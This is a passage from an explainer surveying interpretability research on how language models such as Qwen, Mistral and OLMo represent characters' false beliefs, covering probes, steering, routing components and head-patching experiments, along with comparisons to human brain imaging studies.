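Noor will believe the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. Neither the statement's truth nor whether she saw the swap predicts her belief on its own, and these linear probes can only add up separate effects. The network had therefore probably combined the two facts to some extent already.

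Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activity in various directions while the model answered questions. Pushing towards "Noor believes this" hardly changed the model's accuracy. A direction that pointed from other combinations of belief and truth towards "Noor believes this, but it is false" worked better. It came from a probe trained on both properties at once.

| Model | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief | Both versions of a story correct |
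|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, before | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Random pushes had little effect, so the direction does affect the models' answers. It is less clear that it represents the character's belief. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but did worse on true ones, and the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed. A general push towards the outdated answer would have the same result. Mistral improved overall, but it had started with a strong bias towards the real state of affairs. If it was already somewhat sensitive to what Noor had seen, weakening this bias could have been enough to improve its answers.

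The direction carried over to other questions. It raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40% when the model had to predict what a character would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer the belief from an action. In the second case, accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

### Storing a colour and choosing which one to report

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines where in the network a language model separates what someone believes from what is true. The models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the facts.

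The researchers used a search program to find a small component of the network's activity that controls the answer. Copying this component from a run about a red cup into a run about a blue one should change the answer from blue to red. They first looked at the activity at the colour word, where a component found with questions about beliefs also changed answers about reality. Its effect on those answers was 89% to 95% as large as its effect on answers about beliefs. The network apparently stores the colour there in much the same way whether it is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the cup's real colour.

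They then looked at the end of the question, where they copied in a component from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. In every test, a model that would have reported the cup's real colour instead reported the colour Anna believed it to be. If the component carried a colour, the model should have given the hat's colour, which it never did. The component therefore selects which of the stored colours to report, and Steele and colleagues call it a router.

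A separate router selects the real colour. Removing the belief router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the belief router.

The study also shows how a probe can mislead. At the colour word in one model, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The component that controls the answer at that point does not separate belief from reality, though a researcher with only the probe result might have concluded that the model does so there.

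In other texts, the model had to infer the character's belief. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Switching which painter Carol saw changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When the text stated the belief, adding a clause about what the character saw made no difference to that model. Inferred and stated beliefs still shared much of the same stored component.

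These results come from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sentences were short and nearly all about colours. The models did not have to predict what anyone would do.

A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that the router is not specific to beliefs. The researchers gave three smaller models sentences in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. They trained a component to control one kind of sentence and applied it to the others. On a scale where 0 means no better than a random component and 1 means as good as on the kind it was trained on, the component averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in the three models.

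The sentences in this comparison stated the beliefs outright. In the first study, models of about the same size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen. The shared router is therefore evidence about how models keep different versions of the facts separate, but little evidence about how they work out what someone believes.

The companion study also provides evidence on whether researchers can trust what a model reports. In one test, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one component of Qwen2.5-3B's activity always changed the colour it reported but never the person it chose. A different component controlled the choice. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the person chosen in 49% of cases.

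### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and colleagues asked whether a model solves false-belief tasks by using a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds, by recalling familiar stories, or by using a more general mechanism. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the tests on Google's Gemma-2-27B.

They compared beliefs with two other things that can become outdated: a photograph, as in Debbie Zaitchik's control for the Sally-Anne task, and a list in the programming language Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so `b` stays the same when `a` later changes. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

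| What the question is about | Outdated version | Up-to-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Where Alice would look for a food truck | The truck moves after Alice has driven away | Alice sees the truck move |
| Where a photograph shows the truck | The photographer takes the picture before the truck moves | The photographer takes it after the truck has moved |
| An item in list `b` | `b` is a copy of `a`, made before `a` changes | `b` is another name for `a` |

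The belief and photograph stories each came in three versions, about a food truck, a change of hair colour and a library book. In every task, something records a situation, the situation changes, and the model has to answer according to the record.

### Swapping the output of one head at a time

The researchers ran the model on two matched prompts to find out what each head contributes. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second, at the last token before the answer, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads in Qwen.

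Suppose that in the first story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses it, so she would look on Elm Avenue. In the second story the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice sees it, so she would also look on Elm Avenue. If a head carries the answer, copying its output from the first story into the second should change nothing, since both stories have the same answer. If the head carries the information that Alice's belief is outdated, the model should treat her belief in the second story as outdated and answer "Juniper Lane". That answer is wrong for both stories, so the model could not have got it by copying the first story's answer.

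Another comparison swapped the locations but kept Alice's belief outdated in both stories or up to date in both. A head that carries the answer should then have an effect. A third comparison changed both the answer and whether her belief was outdated.

The researchers measured each effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If L is a logit in the ordinary run and L\* is the logit after the swap, a head's score is

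[L\*(predicted answer) − L\*(correct answer)] − [L(predicted answer) − L(correct answer)]

where the predicted answer is the one the model should give if the head carries the information in question. A positive score means that the swap moved the model towards it.

Two largely separate groups of heads emerged:

- **Divergence heads**, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, respond to whether a belief, photograph or list still fits the current state of affairs.
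- **Retrieval heads**, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieve the answer.

When both the status of the belief and the answer changed, the effect was roughly the sum of the two separate effects. For each head, the researchers added its scores from the first and second comparisons. Across all heads, these sums correlated at 0.98 with the scores from the third comparison, compared with 0.81 for the first set of scores alone and 0.72 for the second. In Gemma, the correlation for the sums was 0.99.

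The correlation could be high just because neighbouring heads have similar effects. To check this, Sahin and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer 5,000 times. With negative scores set to zero, the real correlation was 0.97 and no shuffled correlation exceeded 0.46, so the agreement depended on individual heads. It describes how the effects of single swaps are distributed across the network, and doesn't mean that the two groups account for 98% of the model's behaviour.

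### Moving a signal from photographs to beliefs

The same heads tended to matter in all three tasks. Across the network, the divergence scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for Python. But a head could be active in several tasks and carry a different signal in each, so the researchers also moved signals between tasks.

They selected 22 divergence heads using the belief stories. For each head, they calculated the average difference between its outputs for outdated and up-to-date photographs, then pushed its output in that direction while the model answered a question about a belief. This moved the logits towards the other location by 23.2 more than a random push of the same size. A push calculated from the belief stories moved them by 20.9, and one calculated from Python by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the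 push calculated from the task being tested.

| Source of the signal | Effect on belief questions | Effect on photograph questions | Effect on Python questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The belief signal had an advantage on belief questions because the researchers calculated and tested it on the same prompts. The photograph signal worked at least as well without that advantage. This is strong evidence that the two tasks share part of a mechanism, though the weaker transfer elsewhere in the table suggests the signals are not identical.

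When the researchers varied position separately in the Python prompts, the activity of the divergence heads followed whether `b` was a copy much more closely than it followed the position of the answer. This suggests that the divergence signal is not only a record of position. The belief and photograph stories could not show this because they always mentioned the outdated location first, so a head that signaled "use the first location" would have worked equally well.

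Changing the signal at a point just before most of the retrieval heads made those heads shift their attention from one location to the other. Resetting the part of those heads that controls where they attend undid 21% of the effect on the logits for false beliefs and 58% for true beliefs, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads. The signal therefore affects the answer partly by directing the retrieval heads' attention, but much of its effect occurs in other ways.

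A change in logits doesn't always change the answer. In this last experiment, the push lowered Qwen's accuracy on true beliefs from 93% to 64%, a larger drop than any control push caused. Accuracy on false beliefs fell only from 97% to 94%, about the same as after a random push.

Qwen's correct answers could not have revealed this mechanism, because a model with one set of heads for beliefs and another for photographs might have given the same answers. Qwen also uses the same heads for Python lists, which mere recall of false-belief stories would not explain. It may still rely on a template learned from text, but the template would have to be abstract enough to cover both Alice and a copied list.

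The experiments also found no mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. This doesn't settle whether the model has theory of mind, because people also have to recognise that a belief, like a photograph, can become outdated. The tasks hardly test the rest of a theory-like understanding of minds, such as how beliefs combine with desires.

### The comparison with human brains

Neuroscientists have used the same contrast between beliefs and photographs with people. In the version that *Re-imaging the intentional stance* describes, people lay in a brain scanner and read 24 short stories for ten seconds each, then answered a true-or-false question about each one. Half the stories were about someone with a false belief, and half about something like an outdated photograph. In one of the photograph stories, the wind blows an apple off a tree while a photograph of it is being developed.

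Sahin and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Saxe, Nancy Kanwisher and others in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responded much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. If so, people differ from Qwen, which used much of the same machinery for false beliefs and false photographs.

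In a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues, activity in this region carried information about what someone believed but not about whether the belief was true. Qwen's divergence heads did almost the opposite, carrying information about whether a record was outdated but little about its contents. This suggests another difference, though the comparison is loose because the two kinds of recorded activity are very different.

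Researchers also dispute how to interpret the brain scans. In 2011 Alicia Callejas, Gordon Shulman and Maurizio Corbetta asked whether the contrast tests theory of mind or working memory. If stories about beliefs are harder to keep in mind than stories about photographs, a region could respond more to them without being specialised for reasoning about minds. *Taking common ground into account* found that other regions on both sides of the brain also respond more to false beliefs, including areas near the front and along the midline. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, reports that some areas active during false belief reasoning are also active when people work out what someone else sees. This overlap counts against a region devoted only to beliefs, though working out what someone sees is also reasoning about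 a mind.

Brain scans have the same weakness as probes, because a region may be active during a task without being needed for it. The autistic children who passed Zaitchik's photograph task but failed the belief task provide a different kind of evidence about humans. If Qwen depends on its divergence heads for both tasks, damaging them should impair both.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) also applied the neuroscientists' method to 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used ten stories about false beliefs and ten about false photographs to find the units that responded more to the beliefs. Disabling the top 1% of units by this measure did not lower the models' theory-of-mind scores significantly more than disabling random units or the least responsive ones. Disabling units that responded more to hard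 arithmetic than to easy arithmetic lowered those scores more. In these models, a stronger response to false beliefs was a poor guide to which units mattered for theory-of-mind performance.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) obtained a more positive result with 20 models and about 1,400 stories. Disabling the units they selected lowered theory-of-mind scores more than disabling the same number of units that had not responded to the contrast. The difference was small, 0.06 out of a total drop of 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model. They did not compare the selected units with random ones.

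Disabling the selected units also made the models worse at tracking where objects are, a task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. This fits the view that models rely partly on general mechanisms for following a story. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not claim that the models are organised like human brains, partly because nobody has tested their new stories on people in a scanner.

### Several characters, and larger models

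In Sahin and colleagues' experiments, each story came with a question about one character's belief and two possible answers. A signal that a belief is outdated is enough to choose between the answers, but it doesn't identify whose belief it is. If Bob sees an object being moved and Alice doesn't, the model also has to connect each character with the right location.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a mechanism that does this in Llama-3-70B, a larger open model. It links each character to an object and its state, and looks up that link when a question mentions the character. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this mechanism and theirs may be parts of the same process, with the divergence signal determining whether the model looks up the old state or the new one. The linking mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. It might also link each of two photographs to what it shows, which researchers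 could test by repeating the experiment with photographs in place of characters.

Other heads may also be more specialised. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in OLMo and in several models from Pythia, a family of small open models. As one Pythia model got better at belief tasks during training, disabling these heads hurt its performance on those tasks more, which is evidence that the model came to rely on the heads. Showing that the heads are specific to beliefs would also require showing that disabling them does not impair answers to matched questions about photographs.

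Nobody yet knows whether the divergence heads explain success on harder stories. Sahin and colleagues did not test them on the varied stories that ExploreToM generates, on beliefs about beliefs, or on a character who receives several pieces of news in turn. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that models represented the true state of affairs fairly stably, but that their representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. This fragility could help explain why models fail on altered stories.

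Extending these findings to the strongest current models is harder still. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models, and when developers study their own, as Anthropic did with the addition problem, others can't easily repeat the work. The strongest models may also solve the task differently. Researchers prompted Qwen to answer with only a location, but a reasoning model might first write out who saw the truck move. To trace its method, researchers would have to intervene on the written reasoning as well as the network's activity.
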